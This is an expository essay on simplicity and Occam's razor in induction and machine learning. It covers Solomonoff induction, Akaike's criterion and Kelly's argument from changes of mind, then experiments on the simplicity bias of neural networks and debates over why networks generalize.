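A predictor's loss on a sequence is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. Giving the correct bit a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, while giving it a probability of ½ adds one bit. The mixture's total loss on x is therefore −log₂ ξ(x). The sum that defines ξ(x) contains the term w(i) μᵢ(x) and no negative terms, so ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x). Taking −log₂ of both sides shows that the mixture's loss exceeds predictor i's loss by at most −log₂ w(i). This excess is called the "regret". For a predictor with a weight of 1/1,000, the regret is at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence.

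The regret bound holds however the sequence was generated. If one of the processes in the mixture generated it, another theorem shows that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Solomonoff's mixture includes every predictor that a computer could run and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If a program of L bits has weight 2^(−L), the mixture's regret relative to that program is at most L bits.

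In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg argues that the mixture's guarantees don't depend on simplicity. The proofs require only dominance, meaning that the mixture's probability for any sequence is never less than some fixed fraction of each predictor's. Any positive weights provide that. We could shuffle Solomonoff's weights so that some very long programs got the highest weights, and the mixture would still have bounded regret and still converge. Sterkenburg also notes that the same set of mixtures can be described mathematically in other ways that don't involve short programs.

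An advocate can reply that the size of the regret matters in practice. With Solomonoff's weights, the mixture quickly learns any process that has a short program, whereas with shuffled weights it might take far longer. Some bias is also unavoidable, because the weights add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 predictors can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. But favouring short programs helps only if the process has a short program in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the world that the theorem does not prove.

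Solomonoff's predictor also can't run on any computer. Hilary Putnam published the argument for this in 1963. If a computable predictor eventually learned every computable sequence, we could use it to build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of ½ or less. This sequence would be computable, because the predictor is, but the predictor would never learn it, because its log loss would be at least one bit at every step. So a predictor that learns every computable sequence can't be computable.

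Solomonoff answered that the theory could still be a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate, for example by limiting how long the programs may run. Sterkenburg thinks this advice gives almost no guidance. Any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor for some choice of universal computer, and no computable method can learn every computable sequence, as Solomonoff's predictor can.

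Another problem is that the choice of universal computer determines which programs are short. Advocates respond that predictors built on different computers almost always come to agree as data accumulate. Neth shows that this reply conflicts with the appeal to computable approximations. By Putnam's argument, every such approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case they are not guaranteed ever to agree.

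Even the ideal predictor wouldn't always identify the true process. If two hypotheses give the same probabilities to everything observed, as the two control panel rules do, the ratio of their weights never changes.

### When a false model predicts better

The simpler hypothesis sometimes predicts better even though it is false. Suppose y = bx + noise, where x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance σ². One researcher uses the true form of the equation and estimates b from n examples. Another drops x and always predicts 0, which is wrong unless b = 0.

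The researcher who drops x has an average squared error of σ² + b² on new examples. The other researcher's estimate of b is slightly off, and its average squared error is σ²/n (exactly so if the sampled values of x have a mean square of 1). This adds σ²/n to the error of the predictions, for a total of σ² + σ²/n. Dropping x therefore gives better predictions whenever

b² < σ²/n.

With b = 0.2 and σ = 1, the two methods are equally good at n = 25:

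| Examples | True model, error on training data | True model, error on new data | Without x, error on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

With ten examples, the true model has lower error on the training data but higher error on new data. Its training error is too low by 2σ²/n on average because the estimate of b partly fits the noise.

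The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a general correction for this in the 1970s. It takes the log-likelihood of the best-fitting version of a model, which measures its fit, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Under certain conditions, the result is an approximately unbiased estimate of how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same source. In the regression example, if σ is known, Akaike's method keeps x only if the square of the estimated b exceeds 2σ²/n. The threshold is twice the σ²/n in the inequality above because noise makes the squared estimate too large by σ²/n on average.

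In 1994, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's theorem to explain why scientists should care about simplicity. They argued that the number of adjustable parameters matters because it helps us estimate how accurately a model will predict. A scientist can therefore have good reason to use a model she knows is false. Forster and Sober don't have to assume that the world is simple, but they give up the claim that simplicity leads to the truth. Akaike's method doesn't reliably find the true model. If b is exactly 0, it keeps the irrelevant x about 16% of the time, however large n becomes.

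### Simplicity as an efficient route to the truth

Kevin Kelly, another philosopher, thinks that such arguments miss the point, because Occam's razor should help us find the true theory. In objections quoted by Sterkenburg, Kelly says that arguments from statistical learning theory concern only "passive prediction", whereas people act on their beliefs and can thereby change the distribution that the data came from. He also objects that the arguments depend on noise, and would prefer a link between simplicity and truth that doesn't. Sterkenburg accepts these points but regards them as limits on the scope of the whole theory, not as mistakes in its defence of simplicity.

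Kelly's own argument is about how often a researcher has to change her mind on the way to the truth. Suppose she wants to know whether b is exactly zero, and her measurements become increasingly precise. If b isn't zero, she will eventually detect an effect, but this may take arbitrarily long if b is small. If she follows Occam's razor, she answers "b = 0" until an effect appears and then switches, so she changes her mind at most once.

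Suppose instead that she starts with "b is not zero" before seeing any effect. If none appears, she must eventually switch to "b = 0", or she would never reach the truth if b is zero. But b might be too small to have shown up yet, in which case she has to switch back when the effect appears. Her worst case is two changes of mind instead of one. Kelly extends this to questions with many possible effects, such as how many terms a polynomial law contains. Among methods that are sure to reach the truth eventually, those that never go beyond the simplest answer compatible with the data have the fewest changes of mind in the worst case.

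This argument does concern truth, but it doesn't make the simplest answer probable at any given time. A researcher who answers "b = 0" may be wrong for as long as the effect stays hidden. The argument also requires the evidence to settle the question eventually. On the control panel it never does, so a learner could pick the wrong bit and never have to change its mind.

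## Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Most standard neural networks favour simple functions, even before training. The theorems about Occam's razor don't determine which functions a learner favours, but researchers can measure this in a network by setting its weights at random many times and recording which function it computes each time. Most of these measurements come from small networks, and researchers still disagree about how much the training procedure adds to the preference for simple functions.

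### The prior over functions

Even a single unit has the bias. Suppose a unit takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, with values of +1 or −1, and answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. We draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero. Two bits allow sixteen functions, so a method with no preference would produce each of them 6.25% of the time. The unit produces them at these rates:

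| Function | How many there are | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes, always no | 2 | 10.8% |
| Copy one bit, or its opposite | 4 | 10.8% |
| "Both on", "at least one on", and versions with a bit reversed | 8 | 4.4% |
| XOR and its opposite | 2 | 0% |

The unit copies or reverses a bit whenever that bit's weight is larger in size than the other two numbers combined. If b is larger in size than the other two combined, the output never changes. The unit can compute "both on" only when no number is larger in size than the other two combined. This happens 35% of the time, but those cases are split among eight functions, depending on the signs of the numbers, so each function gets only a small share. No choice of numbers gives XOR, which requires a network with a hidden layer.

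The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. Training data rule out some functions but don't change the relative odds of the rest. If f is a thousand times more likely than g under the prior and both fit the data, a random network that fits the data is still a thousand times more likely to compute f than g.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis measured this prior in 2018 for networks that compute functions of bits. As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* recounts, they found that

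P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity and a and b are constants. In standard networks P(f) falls roughly as 2^(−K(f)), so each additional bit of complexity halves the probability. Solomonoff gave his predictors similar weights. The formula is an upper limit, which means that complex functions are always rare but simple functions aren't always common.

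### An experiment with seven-bit functions

Earlier studies couldn't vary this bias much, so they couldn't show whether good performance came from it or from some other property of networks. Chris Mingard, Henry Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis found a way to vary it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. Their network had ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer, and could compute any of these functions. They drew random weights 10⁸ times and estimated each function's complexity by how much a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which exploits repeated passages, could shorten its string.

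To weaken the bias, the researchers made the random weights larger. Each unit in their networks applied an activation function, tanh, to its weighted sum. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero and levels off at −1 and +1. With small weights, units stay on the straight part and respond gradually to changes in the input. With large weights, most units act like switches, and after ten layers a single flipped input bit can change the output almost unpredictably. The researchers compared a standard deviation setting of 1 for the weights, which gives a prior much like that of ordinary networks, with a setting of 8.

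They then chose target functions of varying complexity. For each target, they trained each version 1,000 times from different random weights. They stopped training when the network was right on all 64 training inputs, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. On the simpler targets, the large-weight network made many more errors than the small-weight one. On very complex targets, both did poorly. The small-weight network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the large-weight network usually learned a more complex one.

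### Why an enormous bias can still be too weak

The large-weight network was still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it was about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one. But this bias wasn't strong enough to offset the vastly greater number of complex functions.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, since each additional bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. This is nearly what the researchers found for the small-weight network. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−αK), with α less than 1, the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^((1−α)K). Here is how that works out for functions of 20 bits and 120 bits of complexity:

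| α | One given 20-bit function compared with one given 120-bit function | All 120-bit functions compared with all 20-bit functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³⁰ times as likely | equally likely |
| 0.9 | 10²⁷ times as likely | 1,000 times as likely |
| 0.8 | 10²⁴ times as likely | 1 million times as likely |
| 0 | equally likely | 10³⁰ times as likely |

With α = 0.8, a random network is 10²⁴ times as likely to compute a given 20-bit function as a given 120-bit function. But there are so many more 120-bit functions that the network is still a million times as likely to compute one of them as to compute any 20-bit function.

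A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random training examples, so if there are enough complex functions, many wrong ones will fit. The researchers multiplied such chances by the prior they had measured to predict how complex the functions learned by trained networks would be. The predictions were close for both weight settings, several targets and training sets of different sizes. The calculation does not depend on how gradient descent moves through the weights, so the match suggests that the prior accounted for most of the difference between the two networks.

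In another test, they trained on 100 inputs and discarded every learned function above a complexity limit. As they raised the limit beyond the target's complexity, the learner that picked functions at random made steadily more errors. The small-weight network's error rate hardly changed, because it rarely learned the complex functions that the higher limit allowed. Its bias toward simple functions therefore had much the same effect as a limit on capacity.

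### Digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image data. They trained networks on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. On both, networks with larger initial weights or more layers made more errors on new images. With random weights, the large-weight networks also produced more complex functions, judged by an estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. When they replaced 25% or 50% of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank.

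The image results are weaker evidence than the seven-bit results. The image systems were too large for the researchers to repeat the calculation that had predicted the complexity of the learned functions, so they argue from the similarity of the patterns. They also couldn't make the bias much stronger than it is in standard networks, so they don't know whether standard networks have the best amount of bias. They set out to explain only why networks with so much capacity do well on new data, not why one such network does better than another. They expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training introduces.

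### Which parts of a network produce the bias

Simplicity bias depends on the design of the network, and tanh networks can lose most of it. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave many kinds of network random weights and evaluated each on a grid of two-number inputs, which turns the network's function into a greyscale picture. They measured the picture's frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well its values compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

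The activation function mattered most. The most common one, ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. Doubling a ReLU unit's weighted sum either doubles its output or leaves it at 0, so larger weights mostly stretch the function without changing its shape. With tanh or sine as the activation function, greater depth and larger weights made the functions much more complex.

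Two other common components lower complexity. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the curve. Layer normalization rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread, which stops large weights from having an effect. Multiplying internal values together, as Transformers do, raises complexity. Adding units to a layer increases capacity but doesn't change complexity.

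Almost all of these random ReLU networks were simple, while a random small-weight network in the seven-bit experiment was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. These results can't be compared directly because the two studies used different inputs and different scales of complexity.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless. They suggest that ReLU and the other simplifying components became popular because engineers kept whatever worked on real data, and real data tend to have simple patterns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic search to design the activation function. For image tasks, the search found curves almost identical to ReLU and a smoothed version of it, but for some other tasks it found curves that favour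 more complex functions.

### Does gradient descent add to the bias?

If simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights, almost any procedure that fits the data should find one. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, an earlier paper by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Louis and Joar Skalse, tests this idea. For each setting, the researchers trained between 10,000 and a million networks until they fit the training data, and counted how often each function appeared, treating networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to the test inputs. They then estimated how often each function would appear among networks with random weights that fit the same data. These probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and they matched the results of training well across several kinds of network, data sets and variants of gradient descent. The researchers conclude that the prior is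 the main source of the bias.

The estimates for random networks rely on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Gradient descent could also affect which functions are learned, despite the agreement. If probabilities vary by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, gradient descent could make the better functions ten times more likely and the match would still look excellent.

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the approximation by actually guessing, drawing random weights until a network fit all its training examples. With few examples, these networks did about as well on test data as networks trained by gradient descent. This supports the "volume hypothesis", which says that among networks that fit the training data, those that do well on new data occupy far more of the space of weights. Teney and colleagues found that the result disappears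 with a network they designed to have no preference among frequencies, so random guessing works only if the architecture is suitable.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in Chiang and colleagues' comparison of gradient descent with guessing. They repeated it with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original range of starting weights, gradient descent reached 83.6% accuracy and guessing 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guessing was no better than before. The original weights were so large that they made the network's outputs extreme. As a result, once the network had labelled every training image correctly, the measured error was almost zero and training nearly stopped. With standard starting weights, training continued and moved the boundary between the classes further from the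 training images.

Random guessing is practical only for tiny data sets. A function that assigns yes-or-no labels at random fits 32 examples about once in 4 billion tries. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) therefore uses a method from physics for counting rare states. The networks' weights can only be +1 or −1, and a program explores the possible settings by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it reaches a combination of training and test accuracy, it adds a penalty that makes it less likely to return to that combination. The penalties needed to make it visit all combinations equally often show how many settings of the weights produce each one. Even with weights restricted to two values, some runs took more than three weeks.

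These were the basic network's accuracies on new images of digits and of clothing. "Random" means the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training images.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

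The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew, though for a deeper network trained on digits it grew again between 300 and 600 images. *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) reports that the most common kinds of well-fitting network generally did better than those trained by gradient descent, especially when the networks were narrower. Its training sets were larger, according to Pakman and colleagues, and this may explain the different result. But gradient descent was still ahead in every comparison Pakman and colleagues made, and 600 images is too few to predict what happens with millions.

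The architecture therefore seems to provide a strong bias, and gradient descent improves on it, at least when data are scarce. However, these guessing experiments measure accuracy, not simplicity. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of gradient descent to a wider margin between the decision boundary and the training images. A wide margin makes a function simple in the sense that small changes to an input don't affect its label, but it doesn't necessarily give the function a shorter description.

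### Simple rules come first in training

Another kind of evidence is spectral bias, the tendency of a network to learn the slow waves in a function before the fast ones. Suppose the target is the sum of a slow wave and a fast wave, and each training step removes 10% of the remaining error in the slow wave but only 0.1% in the fast one. After 50 steps, 0.5% of the error remains in the slow wave and 95% in the fast one. If training stops there, the network has learned a simple function. After 5,000 steps, less than 1% of the error remains in either wave, so the network has learned both.

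The order in which a network learns patterns doesn't by itself determine how simple the final function is. That order matters if training stops early, or if a simple rule already fits the data so well that little error remains to drive further learning. Teney and colleagues point out that studies of spectral bias don't separate the effects of architecture from those of gradient descent.

People seem to learn simple rules first too. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to sort cartoon bees into good and bad. The eight bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, each of which had two possible values. A rule based on one feature worked for most bees but not all. For example, if each feature is coded as a bit and the correct answer is the majority of the three bits, copying one bit gives the right answer for six of the eight bees.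 The researchers also trained a network with 20 hidden units on the same problems.

Both the people and the network learned the bees that fit the one-feature rule before the exceptions. The average sensitivity of the functions they used (how often changing one feature changes the answer) rose as they learned. Among 20 people who had gone beyond the one-feature rule, those who relied more on a particular feature while learning also relied on it more when they later judged bees with one feature hidden.

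Some theory supports this tendency, but networks don't always progress from simple to complex functions. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that, in two-layer networks with small starting weights, the hidden units soon respond to only a few different patterns, however many units there are. For data with an XOR-like structure, though, the bias towards simple features grows stronger later in training.

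### Transformers and language models

Transformers have a similar bias before training. Teney and colleagues gave random weights to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly repetitive and easy to compress, although a random model could have produced random-looking text. Changing the activation function had much the same effect as in simpler networks, and ReLU gave the simplest sequences.

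Trained Transformers may be more strongly biased toward simple functions than plain networks are. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small Transformers and plain networks on parity problems, in which the label depends on whether an odd number of bits are on within a hidden half of the input. The Transformers coped better with wrong labels but had trouble learning long parities even with plenty of data, whereas the plain networks kept improving with more data. Paren also cites a 2026 study by Peters and colleagues, who found the simplicity bias of Transformers so extreme that they could construct data sets with noisy labels that Transformers failed to learn.

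Paren attributes the difference to a stronger simplicity bias in Transformers, but other differences may have contributed. The Transformers had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting, and Paren used weight decay and dropout, which discourage memorization, only on the Transformers. Some of their failures were also due to slow learning. Within the fixed number of training steps, a Transformer given more distinct examples sometimes could not fit even the training data.

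We can't assume these results hold for large trained language models. Qiu and colleagues found short codes for such models, but this doesn't show that training produced the simplest of the functions that fit the text equally well.

### Simple by which measure?

These experiments rely on substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity, such as compressed length, frequency and sensitivity. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a measure that works for any network, can be calculated for large trained models and can be used directly in training. Exact proofs about which simple solution training will find mostly apply to restricted cases and do not extend to deep networks.

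Paren lists several rival definitions of a simple feature. For example, a feature might count as simple if a smaller model can learn it, or if it is easy to decode from a network before training. Paren expects these definitions to agree in most practical cases, and they do in many of the experiments. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity.

Parity is an exception because it has a short program but high sensitivity. If the function is the parity of a hidden half of 20 input bits, there are 184,756 ways to choose the half, so specifying it adds only about 18 bits to the program. Yet such functions are hard for networks to learn. This is consistent with the formula for P(f), which doesn't guarantee that a function with a short program is common. The preference researchers have measured is therefore not for short programs in general.

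## Does a preference for simple functions explain generalization?

A preference for simple functions partly explains why neural networks do well on new data from the training distribution. Weakening the preference makes networks generalize worse, but mainly on problems that have a simple solution. A full explanation also has to account for why so many real problems have simple solutions, which researchers disagree about.

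### Networks that can memorize their data

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the puzzle famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took a standard set of images and gave every training image a random label, so that a frog might be labeled "truck". No rule connects such labels with the images, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. Ordinary image networks with ordinary training fit them easily, even when the images were also replaced with random noise. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also did well on new images.

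| Training labels | Error on training images | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | low | low |
| Random | low | high |

The theorems about capacity can't explain the first row. These networks have more weights than training examples, and the class of functions they can compute has a very high capacity. The part of that class that training can reach must also have a high capacity. If its capacity were low, every function in it would have a training error close to its true error. But training on random labels brought the training error close to zero, although the true error is always high with such labels.

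Techniques meant to prevent memorization don't explain the result either. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount that when Zhang and colleagues trained networks without weight decay, dropout and similar techniques, the networks did only slightly worse on new images. Most networks could still fit random labels very well when these techniques were used.

Some models fit training data with wrong labels perfectly and still predict well, which researchers call benign interpolation. A theorem that guarantees a small generalization gap can't apply to these models. Suppose 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, in the training data and in new data alike. Even the best possible model will disagree with 10% of the new labels. A model that fits the training data perfectly has zero training error, so its generalization gap is at least 10%, however much data it has.

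### Double descent

As a class of models grows, error on new data can fall, rise, and then fall again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019 and found it in neural networks and in ensembles of decision trees. The textbook account covers the first fall and the rise, which it attributes to larger classes fitting more of the noise. Belkin and colleagues tested much larger classes and found that the error peaked near the point where the class was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that point it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces double descent back to 1989 work on simpler models.

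An example with two data points shows how it can happen. Suppose the true rule is y = x. The first point, x = 1 and y = 1, is correct. The second has x = 1.1, but noise has changed its y from 1.1 to 2. We fit three models and compare their predictions at x = 2, where the right answer is 2. The third model has an extra feature, s, which is 1 for the second point and 0 for all other inputs.

| Model | Fitted weights | Fits both examples? | Prediction at x = 2 |
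|---|---|---|---|
| bx | b = 1.45 | no | 2.9 |
| a + bx | a = −9, b = 10 | yes | 11 |
| a + bx + cs | a = 0.45, b = 0.55, c = 0.95 | yes | 1.5 |

Only one line passes through both points, and it is very steep because it follows the noise. The third model can fit the points in infinitely many ways, and the table shows the fit with the lowest weight norm. In that fit, s absorbs most of the noise, so the line stays close to the truth.

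Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin found the same pattern in linear regression with many features and in some simplified networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that the fitted function in these cases is the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise and does little harm elsewhere.

The error falls a second time only if the learner chooses well among the functions that fit the training data perfectly. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) mentions later work by Belkin and colleagues, who found that the error curve can have any number of peaks, depending on how the data interact with the learner's inductive bias.

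### The proposed explanation

Belkin, Wilson and others explain these results in much the same way, and Sterkenburg and colleagues divide the explanation into three claims:

1. Training has an implicit inductive bias. Many functions fit the data perfectly, and the training procedure favours some of them, although nobody designed it to.
2. The bias favours simple functions, meaning those with a low norm, a smooth shape or a short description.
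3. Among functions that fit the data, simple ones tend to do better on new data.

Zhang and colleagues proved that when a linear model has more weights than examples, gradient descent started from zero weights finds the lowest-norm weights that fit the data perfectly. The measurements of random and trained networks support the first two claims for neural networks.

The explanation also accounts for double descent. A larger class contains all the functions of a smaller one, so its simplest perfect fit is at least as simple as the smaller class's. But enlarging the class improves predictions only if simpler functions predict better.

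### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that nobody has proved that simple functions predict better, and that the word "simplicity" obscures the lack of proof. The older explanation of generalization rests on a theorem, but the theorem covers only learners that use a low-capacity class of functions or accept a worse fit to the training data in exchange for lower capacity. It doesn't cover learners that fit the training data exactly using a huge class of functions.

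The new explanation relies on the simplicity of individual functions instead. Belkin calls the preference for the smoothest perfect fit "a very pure form of Occam's razor". But a function's norm, smoothness and description length all depend on how we represent it. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links any of these measures to good predictions without also making assumptions about the problem.

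The two-point example shows why such a theorem would be hard to find. Suppose we measure s in different units, so that it is 0.01 for the second example instead of 1. The third model can still express the same functions. But absorbing the noise would now take a weight of about 95 on s, so the perfect fit with the lowest norm becomes a = −8.8, b = 9.8 and c = 1.9. Its prediction at x = 2 is 10.8, almost as bad as the steep line's. In this example, whether the preference for a low norm helps depends on the units used for s.

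The no-free-lunch theorems already imply that every learner needs a bias that suits its problem, so this requirement isn't new. Sterkenburg and colleagues agree, but they see an important difference. Although the older theory can't guarantee that a class contains a good function, it does guarantee, in every domain, that a bad choice of class will probably show up as a high training error. A learner that interpolates has a training error of zero whether its bias suits the problem or not, as the random labels showed. The new explanation therefore depends entirely on the assumption that simple functions are good ones for the problem at hand, and calling this assumption Occam's razor makes it look like an established principle.

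### Can compression fill the gap?

Wilson thinks there is much less to explain. A learner doesn't have to rule out complex functions to avoid overfitting, he argues, because a "soft" preference for simpler ones is enough. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, trained to minimize

misfit + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ²,

where wⱼ is the weight on xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers cost more. If the data lie on a straight line, the best solution is a straight line. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its high powers to fit them perfectly. A familiar model with an obvious simplicity bias can therefore memorize noise and still do well on structured data, just as Zhang and colleagues' networks did.

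Wilson also compared polynomials on three problems of different complexity. A 15th-degree polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-degree polynomial, regardless of the number of training examples.

Wilson uses the description-length bound for a theorem that applies to individual functions. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this family to show, with 95% confidence, that an image classifier with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones, which capacity can't do because it is the same in both cases. A network that has memorized random labels can't be compressed very far, so its bound is weaker.

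This answers part of the objection well. If a trained network has a short codeword in a code fixed beforehand, its small generalization gap follows without any assumption about the world. But the theorem holds for any such code, so it doesn't show that simplicity is what matters. It also doesn't explain why a function with a short codeword fits the labels of real photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that Lotfi and colleagues explain this by the structure of real data sets, which is the kind of assumption that still needs support.

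The bound is also weak for functions that fit noise. If 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a function that fits them all has to encode which ones are wrong, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. The bound's penalty for codeword length is then at least √(0.47 × ln 2 / 2), or about 0.40, however many examples there are. A network that interpolates such data might mispredict only slightly more than 10% of new labels, but this bound can't guarantee an error rate below about 40%.

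### The bias has to match the data

The best evidence that simplicity bias matters comes from experiments that change it. In their seven-bit experiment, Mingard and colleagues varied the bias while holding the network's capacity fixed. Their results suggest that the bias itself helped networks generalize on simple targets, at least in small networks.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture and training procedure on images with either true or random labels. The networks had the same simplicity bias in both cases but did well on new images only when trained on true labels, so simplicity bias is not sufficient for good generalization.

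A simplicity bias isn't always necessary for generalization. A learner that considers only ten complicated functions will do well if one of them happens to be right. A learner needs a bias towards functions that describe its data, and a simplicity bias is one way to have that.

Mingard and colleagues describe a way to measure how well a network's bias matches a data set. Let P(S) be the probability that a network with random weights fits all m examples in a training set S. A PAC-Bayes bound then limits the error on new data to roughly ln(1/P(S))/m. If one in a million random networks fits all 64 examples in a training set, the limit is about 22%.

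For any 64 inputs with yes-or-no labels, the probabilities of all 2⁶⁴ possible labellings add up to 1, so a network that is more likely than chance to fit some labellings must be less likely than chance to fit others. The average probability of a labelling is 2⁻⁶⁴, and at that probability the upper limit on the error rate is 69%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Some researchers would explain generalization without mentioning the data, by describing the network's preferences as a restriction on the functions it can effectively learn. The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, reply that any such restriction is the same for random labels as for real ones. Only the data differ, so an explanation of why networks generalize from real labels but not from random ones has to include the data.

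### Is the world simple?

Perhaps simple functions fit real data because the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a "principle of nomic simplicity", that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this principle, but argues that inductive reasoning has to start from some basic principle and that this is a good candidate.

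Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that a claim as general as "the world is simple" explains much about machine learning. They add that machine learning's success might be evidence for this claim, but we would need some independent evidence for it before using it to explain that success.

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick gave a more specific argument in 2017. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions from n bits to a yes-or-no answer, so most of them take about 2ⁿ bits to describe. When n exceeds about 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe, and even a black-and-white image of 17 by 17 pixels has 289 bits. Networks of realistic size can't compute most of these functions, so they can succeed only if the functions people care about are among the exceptions. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue that they are in physics, where the important formulas tend to be low-degree polynomials, involve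 only local interactions and have symmetries.

Batterman and Woodward agree that facts about the world matter, but don't think this argument explains image recognition. Even if the laws that govern light and matter are simple, "contains a dog" may not be a simple function of the pixels. They suspect that image networks compute quite complicated functions.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue from data sets instead of physical laws. Almost all possible data sets are incompressible, but those found in practice rarely are. For example, random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to write down. If a much shorter program can produce the real labels from the images, the labels contain a pattern that a learner could find. According to Wilson, a co-author, the team also showed that networks designed for images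 have a useful bias for tabular data, because both kinds of data are compressible.

This is good evidence that real data are far from random. But a short description doesn't guarantee that a network will find the pattern, because the data have to be simple in a way that suits the network. Parity, for example, has a short description, but networks have trouble learning it.

### Local facts

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general principle of simplicity justifies inductive reasoning. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he argues that facts about a particular subject justify the inferences we make about it. If a few samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature, we can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element usually have the same melting point. A few samples of wax don't justify the same conclusion, because "wax" is a name for many different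 mixtures. If Norton is right, "choose the simpler hypothesis" is good advice only where it is shorthand for a fact about the subject.

Batterman and Woodward take a similar view of neural networks. They deny that any ranking of hypotheses, by simplicity or anything else, leads to good predictions in every domain. They credit Elliott Sober with the same idea about simplicity in evolutionary biology.

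Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree with Norton about the older theory, because its reasons for trading fit against capacity don't depend on the subject matter. For interpolating networks, however, they think local facts might fill the gap. They call this a "retreat" because it replaces one general principle with a separate investigation of each domain.

Some of these local facts may be about how researchers collect, sort and label data. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that these choices partly explain why data sets contain simple patterns. CIFAR-10, for instance, has classes for frogs and trucks but none for things that are hard to classify. Batterman and Woodward likewise note that few training images fall between a cat and a dog, which makes the two easier to separate.

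This can't be the whole explanation. Researchers don't build simple patterns into the pixels by hand. They collect text from the internet with much less sorting, so its patterns must come mostly from language itself and what people write about.

### The statistics of photographs

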